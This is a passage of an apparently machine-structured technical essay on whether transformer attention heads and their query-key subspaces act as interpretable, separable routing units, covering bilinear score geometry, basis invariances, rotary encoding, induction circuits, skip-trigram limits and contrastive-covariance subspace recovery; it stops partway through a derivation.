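# Are attention heads, or their query-key subspaces, interpretable and separable routing units in transformers?

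## What does an attention head compute, and when would it count as a routing unit?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps one vector for each position, and predicts the next token. Most of its parts work on one position at a time, but attention heads move information between positions. Each attention layer runs several heads in parallel. A head routes information in the sense that it scores the current and earlier positions, turns the scores into weights, and copies a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one.

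Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, and researchers often work by describing what individual attention heads do. This practice rests on the claims that a head has one role, that the space where its queries and keys are compared splits into clean parts, and that its work can be understood without reference to other heads. Some of these claims could be true while others are false. For instance, a head could do two unrelated jobs and still keep them in cleanly separate parts of that space.

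### Queries, keys and values

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back through another. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a head often works in only 64 or 128.

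Write $x_i$ for the residual vector at the position that receives information, and $x_j$ for the vector at a position the information might come from. The head multiplies these vectors by learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The attention score is the dot product of query and key, which the standard formula, as in *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026), divides by the square root of the head dimension. A softmax then turns the scores into the attention pattern $A$:

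$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The division keeps scores from growing with the number of coordinates in the vectors. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. Its sum stops at position $i$ because a language model must not use the tokens it has yet to predict. The head then adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

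Query and key weights act only through their product, as do value and output weights, so Elhage and colleagues describe a head by two matrices. The query-key (QK) matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head attends. The output-value (OV) matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from there. They justify the split with a thought experiment on models that have only attention layers. If one runs such a model, records every attention pattern, and runs it again with those patterns held fixed, the output becomes a linear function of the tokens. All the nonlinearity was in the patterns, so one can study the QK and OV sides as two fairly simple objects.

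Routing depends mostly on the QK matrix, but the OV matrix also matters. Elhage and colleagues saw heads put their attention weight on a default position, such as the first token, when nothing in the text matched. The value vectors at that position are small, so the head moves almost no information even though the attention map shows a large weight there.

### The score as a bilinear form

Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score gives

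$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

This is a bilinear form: linear in $x_i$ when $x_j$ stays fixed, and linear in $x_j$ when $x_i$ does. If each residual vector is a sum of parts, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of parts, one from the query side and one from the key side. (Most models rescale the residual vector before a head reads it. One can fold the fixed part of that step into the weights, which leaves a single scale factor per position.)

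The QK matrix is large but has low rank. Most of the toy models that Elhage and colleagues trained had twelve 64-dimensional heads and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Each QK matrix was therefore 768 × 768, but its rank was at most 64 because it factors through a 64-dimensional space. A head's queries thus depend on a subspace of at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. The same is true of its keys, but the two subspaces can differ.

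A small example shows the machinery at work. Let $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ be three orthogonal unit directions in the residual stream, each standing for one property of a token, and let

$$\frac{W_{QK}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = 4\,(f_1 f_1^\top + f_2 f_2^\top + f_3 f_3^\top)$$

so that each property matches itself with strength 4 and ignores the others. A query carries property 1, and three keys carry properties 1, 2 and 3. The scores are 4, 0 and 0. Since $e^4 \approx 54.6$, the matching key gets a weight of 54.6 / (54.6 + 1 + 1), or about 0.965, and each of the others about 0.018.

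How closely this resembles a clean switch depends on the other keys. If the same match competes with 99 keys that score zero, its weight falls to about 0.36, and the match strength would have to rise to about 7.9 to bring the weight back to 0.965. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) raise the same difficulty in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* about their own method, which explains individual scores. They point out that positions compete for attention, so explaining why a head attended to one token may also require explaining why it didn't attend to the others.

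### What the scores leave open

Much of the geometry of a head's queries and keys is arbitrary. Whether two keys "point in similar directions" can change without changing any attention score. For example, a head with two dimensions might have two keys, (1, 0) and (0, 1), at right angles. If we add the second coordinate of every key to its first, and subtract the first coordinate of every query from its second, the keys become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. A query $(a, b)$ becomes $(a, b-a)$, and its dot products with the two keys are still $a$ and $a + (b - a) = b$.

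The general rule takes one line. For any invertible matrix $S$, replace $W_Q$ by $S W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $S^{-\top} W_K$, where $S^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse:

$$(S W_Q x_i)^\top (S^{-\top} W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top S^\top S^{-\top} W_K x_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates that a head of dimension $D$ has $D^2$ degrees of freedom that no data could determine. For a 64-dimensional head in a 768-dimensional stream, that is 4,096 degrees of freedom among 98,304 query and key weights, or one for every 24 weights.

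Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that norms, angles and cosine similarities among a head's keys depend on the basis in which its queries and keys are written, while the subspace of the residual stream that the head reads from does not. Their test case is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. They do not dispute that KeyDiff works, but two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function can lead it to discard different tokens, so the cosines cannot explain the computation. They propose a measure of closeness that does not depend on the basis, in which two keys are close if swapping one for the other changes the scores little, averaged over the queries that actually occur.

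Training produces one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights may not hold for other trained models. Yao and colleagues raise and accept this objection, and ask anyone who generalises from such geometry to show first that it recurs across random seeds and training runs. That seems the right burden of proof for a claim about how heads work in general.

Adding a constant $c$ to every score in one row also leaves the softmax weights unchanged, because the numerator and every term of the denominator pick up the same factor $e^{c}$, which cancels. Scores of 14, 10 and 10 give the first key the same weight, 0.965, as scores of 4, 0 and 0. For a given query, the weights therefore depend only on the differences between the keys' scores.

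Bias terms show how much can vanish this way. Suppose the head adds a constant vector $b_Q$ to every query and $b_K$ to every key. Leaving out the common scale factor, the score expands into four terms:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \;+\; b_Q^\top W_K x_j \;+\; x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K \;+\; b_Q^\top b_K$$

The last two terms do not involve $j$, so they are the same for all keys and drop out. Morrow concludes that a key bias cannot have any effect, and in training runs on a small character-level model, the gradient on the key bias was numerically zero. The query bias remains in the second term and matters for interpretation because it gives some keys an advantage whatever the query contains.

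A property that every key shares also adds the same amount to every score. Its term may be the largest in a decomposition of the score and still have no effect on where the head attends.

### Rotary position encoding

So far the score depends on what two positions contain and not on how far apart they are. Many current models bring in distance by rotary position encoding (RoPE). As *FPTQuant* (2025) describes the method, it splits the head's coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. Queries and keys both turn, and in their dot product only the difference between the two positions remains:

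$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top R(j-i)\, W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

A head in such a model has no single QK matrix. It has a family of them, one for each distance. (The argument about key biases changes too. If the model adds the bias before the rotation, the bias turns with the key's position, its contribution differs from key to key, and it no longer cancels.)

The family varies more in some heads than in others. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, splits the QK matrix at each distance into a fixed content term, $W_Q^\top W_K$, and a positional remainder. Bento then uses only the model's weights to calculate the ratio of their squared sizes, averaged over a range of distances, and compares it with how strongly each head behaves as an induction head, a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token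 and copies what came after it. In four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74, and the ten strongest induction heads in each model had ratios in the bottom 30 percent. Bento interprets this as evidence that a low ratio is necessary but not sufficient for induction, though a rank correlation of that size cannot establish necessity. The result does suggest that a single content matrix is a tolerable summary of some heads and a poor summary of others.

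Rotary encoding also narrows the freedom to change basis, because the matrix $S$ must preserve the scores at every distance between tokens, which requires it to commute with all the rotations. Yao and colleagues show that this allows only one rotation and one rescaling within each pair of coordinates, so a 64-dimensional head has 64 degrees of freedom instead of 4,096. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), the only other freedom on the query-key side is renumbering the heads, and rotary encoding does not reduce the matching freedom between value and output weights.

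Angles are still unreliable, because each pair of coordinates can be rescaled independently. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) in a four-dimensional head are orthogonal. Tripling the first pair of coordinates in every key and dividing it by three in every query leaves every score unchanged at every distance, but raises the cosine between these two keys from 0 to 0.8.

Some models also normalise their queries and keys with learned gains. The appendix of *WUSH-KV* (2026) shows that the only change generic gains still allow in these models is flipping the sign of a whole pair. Sign flips preserve lengths and angles, so the cosine between two keys is at least well defined. Whether a method can use directions in key space therefore depends partly on the architecture.

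### Features and interference

A feature is a property of the input, such as "this token is a first name", that the model represents as a direction or a small subspace. A QK subspace is a low-dimensional part of the head's query and key space where the head matches one feature. The three directions in the worked example were one-dimensional features.

Real models probably have more features than the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of these neurons communicate through the stream. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions. It causes interference, in which one feature distorts the reading of another that overlaps with it. If the second key in the worked example scored 2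 instead of 0 against a query for property 1, the weight on the true match would fall from 0.965 to about 0.867.

A head is monosemantic if it has one describable role and polysemantic if it has several unrelated ones. To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many dictionaries could reproduce the same activations. The training penalty on using many features at once narrows the choice, but Yao and colleagues caution that such constraints do not in general remove the ambiguity. An SAE's features are therefore a proposed vocabulary for describing the model. To check what a part of the model does, researchers use ablation, which means removing the part or replacing its output, in the simplest case by multiplying it by zero, and seeing what changes.

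### Four tests of a routing unit

O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, writes that mathematicians understand real bilinear forms well, but how the forms inside trained heads relate to language processing is still poorly understood. Knowing a head's formula is therefore not enough to know its function. Here, a routing unit is a part of the model that determines, for one describable condition, where information moves from and to. Four tests help apply this definition, and a head or a QK subspace might pass some and fail others.

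The single-condition test requires one description that holds over all the text the model handles, not just a narrow set of prompts. When Kamath and colleagues label a head in a diagram, they note that the label describes its role on that prompt and that they do not expect the head to play only that role elsewhere. The description must also rule out some attention patterns. "Attends to relevant tokens" would fit any head, but "attends to the token after the last occurrence of the current one, and to the first token if there is none" could prove false on new text.

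The separation test requires the features that a head matches to occupy separate subspaces. Whether two keys are orthogonal depends on the choice of basis $S$, so it is safer to define separation by the scores. Features $a$ and $b$ are separate when the cross terms $f_a^\top W_{QK}\, g_b$ and $f_b^\top W_{QK}\, g_a$ are close to zero and each feature's match with itself is large, where $f_a$ is the direction of feature $a$ on the query side and $g_b$ is the direction of feature $b$ on the key side. With rotary encoding, this must hold at every distance that matters. The rank of the QK matrix allows at most $d_{\text{head}}$ one-dimensional matches with no cross terms, so a head that matches more features than this must have some interference between them.

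Kamath and colleagues describe an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". In the heads that lead the model to "Sue", query features for "Mary" match key features for "token after 'Mary'". Features for the name of an aunt or uncle also appear in both the queries and the keys, and match each other. The cross terms between the two matches are weak, so the matches look separable on that prompt. But the heads respond to both conditions, which is evidence against describing them by a single one. Kamath and colleagues call this account a dramatic oversimplification because several other pairs of features contribute to the same scores.

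The next test is to change the feature and check whether attention shifts to where the description predicts. Ablation alone is not enough, because it can show that a head matters without showing which condition the head responds to. Kamath and colleagues ran an intervention test on a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. They had found some heads that attend from the colour to the fruit when the two fit, and others that do so when they clash. On the query side, they turned down a "yellow" feature and turned up a "red" one. The heads for a fitting colour attended less to "banana", the heads for a clashing colour attended more, and the answer flipped from yes to no. The shift in attention is stronger evidence than the flipped answer, because an answer can flip for many reasons. A change in the score would not have been enough either, because a change common to all keys cancels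 in the softmax.

The independence test requires that one can understand the unit without the other heads. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads of one layer run in parallel and add their outputs, so none of them receives input from the others. But a head in a later layer reads a stream to which earlier heads have already written. The induction heads in their two-layer models depend on a head in the layer below, which copies information about each token to the position after it. Without that head, an induction head would have nothing to match. Heads can also substitute for one another. A head may put no weight on some token only because another head already does that job, and one routing job may be spread over several heads. In grouped-query attention, several heads also share one key matrix (eight heads per matrix in Llama-2-70B, by Morrow's figures), so editing the keys of one head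 changes the keys of every head that shares the matrix.

How strict the independence test is depends on what we accept as a description of the input. Suppose "the previous token was 'Aunt'" is a feature in the residual stream. Then we can say what an induction head matches without mentioning the earlier head that wrote the feature. But explaining the whole path from tokens to attention pattern requires tracing the feature back to that earlier head.

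## Do single heads have clean roles in small transformers?

The strongest case for treating a head as a routing unit comes from models small enough to analyze piece by piece. Elhage and colleagues first studied transformers with one attention layer and no MLP layers (the blocks that transform each position separately). They then added a second attention layer, whose heads can use the output of heads in the first.

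### Reading a one-layer model off its weights

The output of such a one-layer model is a sum with one term for each route from a token to the prediction. Let $t_j$ be a vector with a 1 in the slot for the token at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. $W_E$ turns tokens into residual vectors, and $W_U$ turns residual vectors into logits, the raw scores for each candidate next token. Then

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

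The first term depends only on the current token, so it can capture little more than which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). Two tables describe what each head $h$ adds. The first, $W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E$, gives the attention score for every possible pair of current and earlier tokens. The second, $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$, gives how much attending to an earlier token raises or lowers the logit of each next token.

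Combining one entry from each table gives a skip-trigram, a pattern "A … B → C" in which an A somewhere earlier makes C more likely right after B. For example, in "Israel … K → nes", the model is starting to spell "Knesset". With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but there are far too many numbers to keep in mind.

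The largest entries showed that most heads use much of their capacity for copying. They attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, and make those tokens more likely. Some heads partly specialise in copying words that are tokenized differently with and without a leading space. For example, tokenizers often have a single token for " Ralph" with the space but split "Ralph" without it into "R" and "alph". At "R", these heads attend back to " Ralph" and predict "alph".

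One sentence can describe copying even though it covers thousands of skip-trigrams. It is harder to treat a head as a list of separate skip-trigrams, because the entries constrain one another: the current token appears only in the attention table and the next token only in the output table. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues call these patterns bugs and found them often.

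The researchers used eigenvalues to detect copying without reading billions of entries. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue in a head's output table means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination, as when plural words might make other plural words more likely. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so a large surplus of positive ones suggests copying. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads were significantly copying by this measure, which agreed with what the researchers saw when they read the entries.

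They warn that positive eigenvalues do not prove copying. A table for two tokens shows why:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column lists the effects of attending to one token. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, here −1 + 4 = 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that attending to a token raises its own logit on average across tokens.

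### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues found that heads in small two-layer models build on one another mainly to form induction heads. Suppose "D" appears again in a text that has already mentioned "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley".

1. At the first "urs", a first-layer head attended to the position just before it and wrote "the previous token was D" into the residual stream. A head that does this everywhere is a previous-token head.
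2. At the second "D", the induction head forms a query from the current token. Its keys read what the previous-token head wrote, so the first "urs" has a key that matches "D" and gets a high score.
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies "urs" and raises its logit.

Elhage and colleagues call the second step K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters through the keys. If the previous-token head puts all its weight on the position before $j$, the induction head's score contains the term

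$$t_i^\top\, W_E^\top\, W^{\text{ind}}_{QK}\, W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\, W_E\; t_{j-1}$$

The four matrices in the middle multiply to give a table with a row and a column for every token. If the entries on its diagonal are large, the score is high whenever the token before $j$ is the same as the current token.

This account predicts that the matching table and the head's output table should both have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored extremely high on both. The researchers had first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition, but the eigenvalue test adds evidence beyond that. They measured K-composition by the size of a product of weights, and a large product need not have positive eigenvalues.

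They also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still found the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence, even though the statistics of ordinary text couldn't help. This is strong evidence that the description holds far outside the training text, but it can't rule out that the heads do something else when nothing repeats.

A later correction fixed a bug that had hidden some of the composition between heads. The corrected figure shows a slightly less clean circuit, in which two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The link to the previous-token head remained as important as before.

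In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah, one of the framework's authors, restates these roles in terms of features. For any feature X, prev(X) is the feature "X was present at the previous token", and say(X) is a feature that makes the model more likely to output X. A previous-token head turns X into prev(X), and a copying head turns X into say(X). An induction head also turns X into say(X), and its QK matrix matches X in the query with prev(X) in the key. The QK matrix can also match prev(Y) in the query with "Y was two tokens back" in the key, so the head can match longer stretches of repeated text.

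The restatement explains why the eigenvalue test worked. In a small model, token embeddings serve roughly as the X features, and the unembedding vectors (the rows of $W_U$, one per token) serve as the say(X) features. A head that sends each X to its own say(X) then has a roughly diagonal table, so the table's eigenvalues are positive. Olah offers this as an informal clarification and reports no new measurements.

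An induction head has one role in the sense that it applies the same relation to every token X. But a QK matrix of rank 64 cannot match 50,000 tokens without cross terms, so a head could pass the single-condition test and still fail the separation test.

### A whole algorithm in named heads

*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) traces a longer computation from start to finish. Each prompt contains examples that define some symbols and functions, followed by a new question. In one possible prompt, A is red, B is blue, D is pink, and "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The function S therefore outputs its second argument, its first, and its second again, so the answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue". Test prompts combine definitions in ways that never occurred in training, so the model cannot answer from memory.

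The model has an encoder that reads the prompt and a decoder that writes the answer, with two layers each. Each layer has eight heads of dimension 16, and the residual stream has 128 dimensions. After training on 10,000 prompts, the model answered 94% of 2,000 new ones correctly. To produce the first "blue" in the example, the main heads do the following:

| Head | Where it attends | What it passes on |
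|---|---|---|
| Question-broadcast | From each symbol in the definitions to its copy in the question | "B" receives "third in the question" |
| Primitive-pairing | From each colour to its symbol | "blue" receives "third in the question" from "B" |
| Primitive-retrieval and function-retrieval | From each colour in S's output to the colour's symbol and to "S" | The first "pink" receives the positions of "D" and "S", which together place "D" third in "B S D" |
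| Right-hand-side scanner | From the start of the answer to the first colour in S's output | The start of the answer receives "third" |
| Output | From the start of the answer to a colour whose symbol is third in the question | The answer receives "blue" |

The heads pass along information about positions without having to represent what S means. Tang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the function from the model's activations, but the classifiers did no better than chance.

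The output head put its largest weight on the correct next token more than 90% of the time for the first three tokens of an answer. To test their causal account, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information of "A" and "B" where the question-broadcast head reads it, while holding the output head's queries fixed. The output head's attention moved from "red" to "blue", as expected, and randomly shuffling the positions had no systematic effect of this kind. This meets the intervention test for attention, but the model's answers changed less, with accuracy falling only from 94% to 76%, partly because two other decoder heads do similar work to the output head.

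Single-head ablations also show this redundancy, since removing any one head did not significantly harm performance because several heads support each step. To check that the later keys depend on the question-broadcast head, Tang and colleagues removed it together with a second head that works similarly.

The heads' roles look cleanly divided partly because of the method. Tang and colleagues looked for a minimal circuit that could produce the behaviour on its own, and pruned it until each remaining head had a unique role. The circuit therefore simplifies the full model, which contains backups. Even within the circuit, the roles are not fully separate, since the primitive-retrieval head also acts as a backup for primitive-pairing.

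Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second model with three layers in each half and only four heads per layer, trained on longer functions. It reached 96% accuracy, and every role reappeared, but a single head now did both primitive-pairing and primitive-retrieval. They suspect this happened because the two roles are similar and the model had fewer heads per layer. In both roles a colour attends to its symbol, so a single, broader description could still cover the merged head.

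### Are one-layer models just sets of skip-trigrams?

Elhage and colleagues write that one can simply read skip-trigrams off a one-layer model's weights. But the softmax makes each key's attention weight depend on all the other keys, which they acknowledge in a footnote but do not pursue. A commenter on *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, which concerns small transformers whose heads share functions, says that one-layer attention models are not sets of skip-trigrams.

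A small task proves the point. Suppose every text consists of "hot" or "cold", then "summer" or "winter", then a question mark. The next token should be "yes" for "hot summer" and "cold winter", and "no" for the other two pairs. In a set of skip-trigrams, each earlier word adds a fixed amount to the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The correct answers require

$$\text{hot} + \text{summer} > 0, \quad \text{cold} + \text{winter} > 0, \quad \text{hot} + \text{winter} < 0, \quad \text{cold} + \text{summer} < 0$$

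The first two conditions make the sum of all four amounts positive and the last two make it negative, so no choice of amounts can satisfy all four conditions. A fixed contribution from the question mark doesn't help, because it shifts all four conditions equally.

A one-layer model with two heads can solve the task. At the question mark, the first head gives "cold" a score of 10, either season a score of 0, and everything else −10. If "cold" is present, it takes more than 99.9% of the attention weight, and the head's OV matrix writes nothing. Otherwise the season takes nearly all the weight, and the head writes "yes" for "summer" and "no" for "winter". The second head does the same with "hot" in place of "cold" and the answers reversed. In the first head, the same score of 0 for "summer" therefore leads to nearly full attention when "cold" is absent and almost none when it is present.

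Defenders of the framework accept the example but describe it as competition between skip-trigrams. They argue that the table of scores still describes the mechanism correctly, as long as one remembers that a stronger pattern can block a weaker one. How much this matters in practice depends on how often blocking occurs in trained models.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and tried to predict when each output feature would be active. Their simplest rules are skip-trigrams with features in place of tokens. For one output feature, a single rule, with "If" earlier in the text and "then" at the current position, explained most of what the feature responds to.

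About 100 such rules were enough to describe most features well, although the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared each feature's strongest activations with texts where the feature was completely inactive, so it is weaker evidence of how well the rules handle borderline cases.

Friedman and colleagues also found "absence rules", in which a distractor token draws attention away from the key that would activate the feature. One feature responds to "://" followed later by "com", as in a web address, but an earlier "twitter" suppresses it. They describe such distractors as common from the first layer on, but variously put the share of features that have them at over a quarter, over a third and a majority. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that contained a skip-trigram pattern also contained its distractor. Adding distractor words to the start of a text lowered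 the feature's activation, and each extra copy lowered it further.

So skip-trigrams are a useful approximation, but they compete with each other too often to ignore. But this dispute is mostly about how to read a head's role from its weights. The first head in the hot-and-cold example has a role we can describe, which is to attend to the season unless the text contains "cold", but we can't find that role from the entry for "summer" alone.

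### How clean are induction and previous-token heads?

A related criticism is that researchers identify induction heads on text where induction is possible, and the same heads may do other things on other text. The published reply is that most induction heads are still primarily induction heads, and that previous-token heads are an even clearer case of a single role. If an induction head matches two preceding tokens instead of one, that refines the description of its role rather than adding an unrelated one. I think that distinction is right, but the evidence for the reply is informal because it comes mainly from looking at how the heads behave on many random texts. The reply also includes the caveat that a head with one strong role and a few weak ones would be hard to tell from a truly monosemantic head.

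Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) offer more systematic evidence in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, which studies a two-layer attention-only model trained on ordinary text and code. They labelled its heads as previous-token, current-token or induction heads, and called the rest multigram heads because ablating them mostly harms prediction of common token sequences. They tracked each head's complexity through training. Their measure of complexity is based on how much small changes to the head's weights raise the model's loss. When they grouped the heads by the shape of these complexity curves alone, they recovered the same types. This is good evidence that the labels reflect real differences between heads, because the curves contain no information about attention patterns.

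The labels still leave out a lot. "Multigram head" is a leftover category, and the more complex heads in it tend to have memorised more sequences, so their role is closer to a list of sequences than to a general rule. The two induction heads also differ. Their measured complexity was nearly identical on the full training data, but one was clearly more complex on computer code, and ablating it most harmed predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. Roles can also change during training, as some heads that became previous-token, current-token or induction heads had earlier helped to predict simple token sequences.

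### From small models to language models

The cleanest roles appear where a model has few functions to carry out, enough heads for them, and a task the researchers understand in advance. Tang and colleagues designed their task, so they knew which information had to reach which token. Their model also handled only a narrow format, and its accuracy fell to chance when the function symbol was moved from the middle of the question to the front. The attention-only models trained on text faced a much broader task, and the clear descriptions of their heads mostly cover simple operations such as copying and finding repetitions.

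A large language model probably has far more routing jobs than heads. The merged head in Tang and colleagues' second model shows how one head can combine roles when there are fewer heads, and even previous-token behaviour is spread across several heads in a 67-million-parameter language model. Large models also have MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many heads use the output of these layers, so tables of token pairs no longer describe everything the heads match.

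Elhage and colleagues report that large models also form many induction heads, which rely on the same link to a previous-token head. This is evidence that the mechanism persists in larger models, but it doesn't show how many of the other heads have a role that can be described in one sentence.

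## Can one head's query-key space be split into separate feature subspaces?

If a large model has more routing jobs than heads, a single head will often have to match several features. We could still interpret such a head one feature at a time if each feature had its own subspace of the query-key space. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find these subspaces. They choose a feature, collect keys that match a query on that feature and keys that don't, and look for the directions that account for the difference. They tested the method first on small heads whose features they had designed, then on heads in two language models.

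### A head with two known features

The small heads perform a lookup. Each head receives 16 items, each with two codes and a payload, which is one of ten labels. It also receives a selector, which has only the two codes of one item. The head must attend to the item with those codes and output its payload. This is like having 16 cards, each with a colour, a shape and a number, and being asked for the number on the red triangle.

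In one version of the task, the first code is a list of $r_1$ entries that are each +1 or −1, and the second is a list of $r_2$ such entries. In the other version, the entries come from a standard Gaussian distribution. Fixed random matrices turn the codes into 32-dimensional vectors. With $z_{1,i}$ and $z_{2,i}$ for the codes of item $i$, and $z_1^*$ and $z_2^*$ for those of the selector,

$$x_i = M_1 z_{1,i} + M_2 z_{2,i} + \text{payload} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_q = N_1 z_1^* + N_2 z_2^* + \text{noise}$$

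Items and selectors use different matrices, so the same code points in unrelated directions in an item and in a selector. The head has to learn query and key weights that align these directions.

### Subtracting one covariance from another

To isolate the first code, Lee and colleagues take a query $q$ and two keys. The first code of $k^+$ matches the query's, and the first code of $k^-$ does not. Both keys have the same second code, drawn at random. Averaging over many such triplets gives two matrices and their difference, the contrastive covariance:

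$$C^+ = \mathbb{E}[q\,k^{+\top}], \qquad C^- = \mathbb{E}[q\,k^{-\top}], \qquad \Delta C = C^+ - C^-$$

(The word "covariance" is informal here, since nobody subtracts the means.) The second code contributes the same amount to $C^+$ and $C^-$, so it cancels in the difference. Products of the first code with the second average to zero because the codes are independent and have a mean of zero. What remains is

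$$\Delta C = W_Q N_1 \left( \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1^\top] - \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1'^\top] \right) M_1^\top W_K^\top$$

where $z_1'$ is a first code that doesn't match $z_1$.

The bracket turns out to be very simple. For Gaussian codes, the first average is the identity matrix and the second is zero. For codes of +1s and −1s, the first average is again the identity, but excluding the exact match makes the other codes lean slightly the opposite way, so the second average is $-I/(2^{r_1}-1)$. In both cases the bracket is a positive multiple $c$ of the identity, and

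$$\Delta C = c\,(W_Q N_1)(W_K M_1)^\top$$

The first factor contains the directions that the first code occupies among the head's queries, and the second contains the directions it occupies among the keys. Each factor has $r_1$ columns, so if the columns within each factor are linearly independent, $\Delta C$ has rank $r_1$.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) then recovers the two subspaces. It expresses a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces $\sigma_m u_m v_m^\top$, where the $u$ vectors are orthogonal to one another, as are the $v$ vectors, and each $\sigma_m$ is the size of its piece. Because measurements are noisy, Lee and colleagues estimate the rank by counting how many pieces they need to reach 99% of the sum of the squared sizes. The $u$ vectors of those pieces span the feature's subspace in query space, and the $v$ vectors span its subspace in key space.

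This procedure finds directions in which queries and keys vary together, which is slightly different from finding directions that raise the attention score. A dot product $q \cdot k$ equals the trace of $q k^\top$ (the sum of its diagonal entries), so the average gain in score from a match, before the usual division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, is

$$\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C) = \sum_m \sigma_m\,(u_m \cdot v_m)$$

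A piece with a large $\sigma_m$ adds nothing to this gain if its two vectors are at right angles. The decomposition alone therefore can't show that the head uses a subspace for routing, which has to be tested with an intervention.

### Moving attention by swapping coordinates

Lee and colleagues trained single heads of dimension 8 with codes of 2 to 6 entries, and single heads of dimension 16 with codes of 4 to 12 entries. The heads reached 99% accuracy in every setting except Gaussian codes with dimension 8, where accuracy was about 85%. When the head had enough dimensions to fit both codes, the method recovered the correct rank for each.

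It also recovered their shape. In a 16-dimensional head with codes of three and five entries, the keys and queries projected onto the first code's subspace fell into the same eight clusters at the corners of a cube, one for each combination of three signs.

For the intervention, they took the key of the correct item and the key of another item, and exchanged only the coordinates that lie in the recovered subspace. If $V$ has the subspace's $v$ vectors as its columns, the correct item's key becomes

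$$\tilde{k}_{\text{correct}} = k_{\text{correct}} + V V^\top (k_{\text{other}} - k_{\text{correct}})$$

and the other item's key changes in the opposite direction. Over 51,200 test samples, swapping both codes moved all the attention from the correct item to the other one. Swapping coordinates in random subspaces of the same size moved much less.

The comparison with random subspaces is most informative when the codes are small. A random 12-dimensional subspace of a 16-dimensional head contains, on average, three quarters of the squared difference between any two keys, so swapping it exchanges most of the key regardless of what the subspace represents. The random baseline did rise as the codes took up more of the head's dimensions.

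### What happens when the codes don't fit

Because the matrices that embed the codes are known, we can write the score directly in terms of the codes. Leaving out the noise and the payload,

$$q \cdot k = z_q^\top\, G\, z_k, \qquad G = N^\top W_Q^\top W_K M$$

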